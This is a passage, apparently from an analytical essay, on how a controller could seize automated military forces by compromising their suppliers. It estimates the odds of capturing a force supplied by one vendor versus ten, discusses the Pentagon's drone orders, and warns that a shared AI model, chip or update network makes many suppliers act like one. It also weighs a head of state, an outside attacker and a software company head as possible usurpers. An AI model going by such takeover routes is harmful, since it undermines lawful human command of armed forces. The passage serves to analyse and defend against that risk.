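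That will change if armies replace soldiers with machines that move, repair and recharge themselves. The controller will then only have to wait for governments to buy robot armies for themselves, so the lead time will be however long those purchases take.

Armed forces can reduce the danger by using many independent suppliers. Suppose a controller has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one supplier's systems. If a single supplier equips the whole force, the controller has a 10% chance of getting all of it. If ten independent suppliers equip a tenth each, the chance of getting at least half the force falls to about 1 in 600. The chance of getting at least a tenth rises to 65%, but an army can probably survive losing a tenth of its machines, especially if the rest can fight back.

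Judged by its orders, the Pentagon's drone force is well divided among suppliers. The first orders went to ten companies, and the Pentagon invited 49 to try out for the next round. Neros, the fastest to deliver, had an order for 2,400 of the 20,000 drones, or 12%.

But ten brands that all run the same AI model, use the same radio chip or download updates through the same military network are closer to one supplier than to ten independent ones. Davidson described this danger when he argued that a dominant supplier of military AI would not need other arms makers to join a plot. Buyers have good reasons to choose a common system, since it is cheaper, easier to maintain and better at coordinating machines in battle, and one company's AI may be the best.

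A head of state already commands the armed forces' machines and doesn't have to break into them. For a head of state, the number of suppliers matters less than whether the machines will refuse an illegal order and whether anyone else has to approve it. An outsider would have to defeat military security, find enough automated machines behind it, and keep control while their owners tried to shut them down. The head of a company that supplies the software has lawful access to the systems but no lawful authority to command them.
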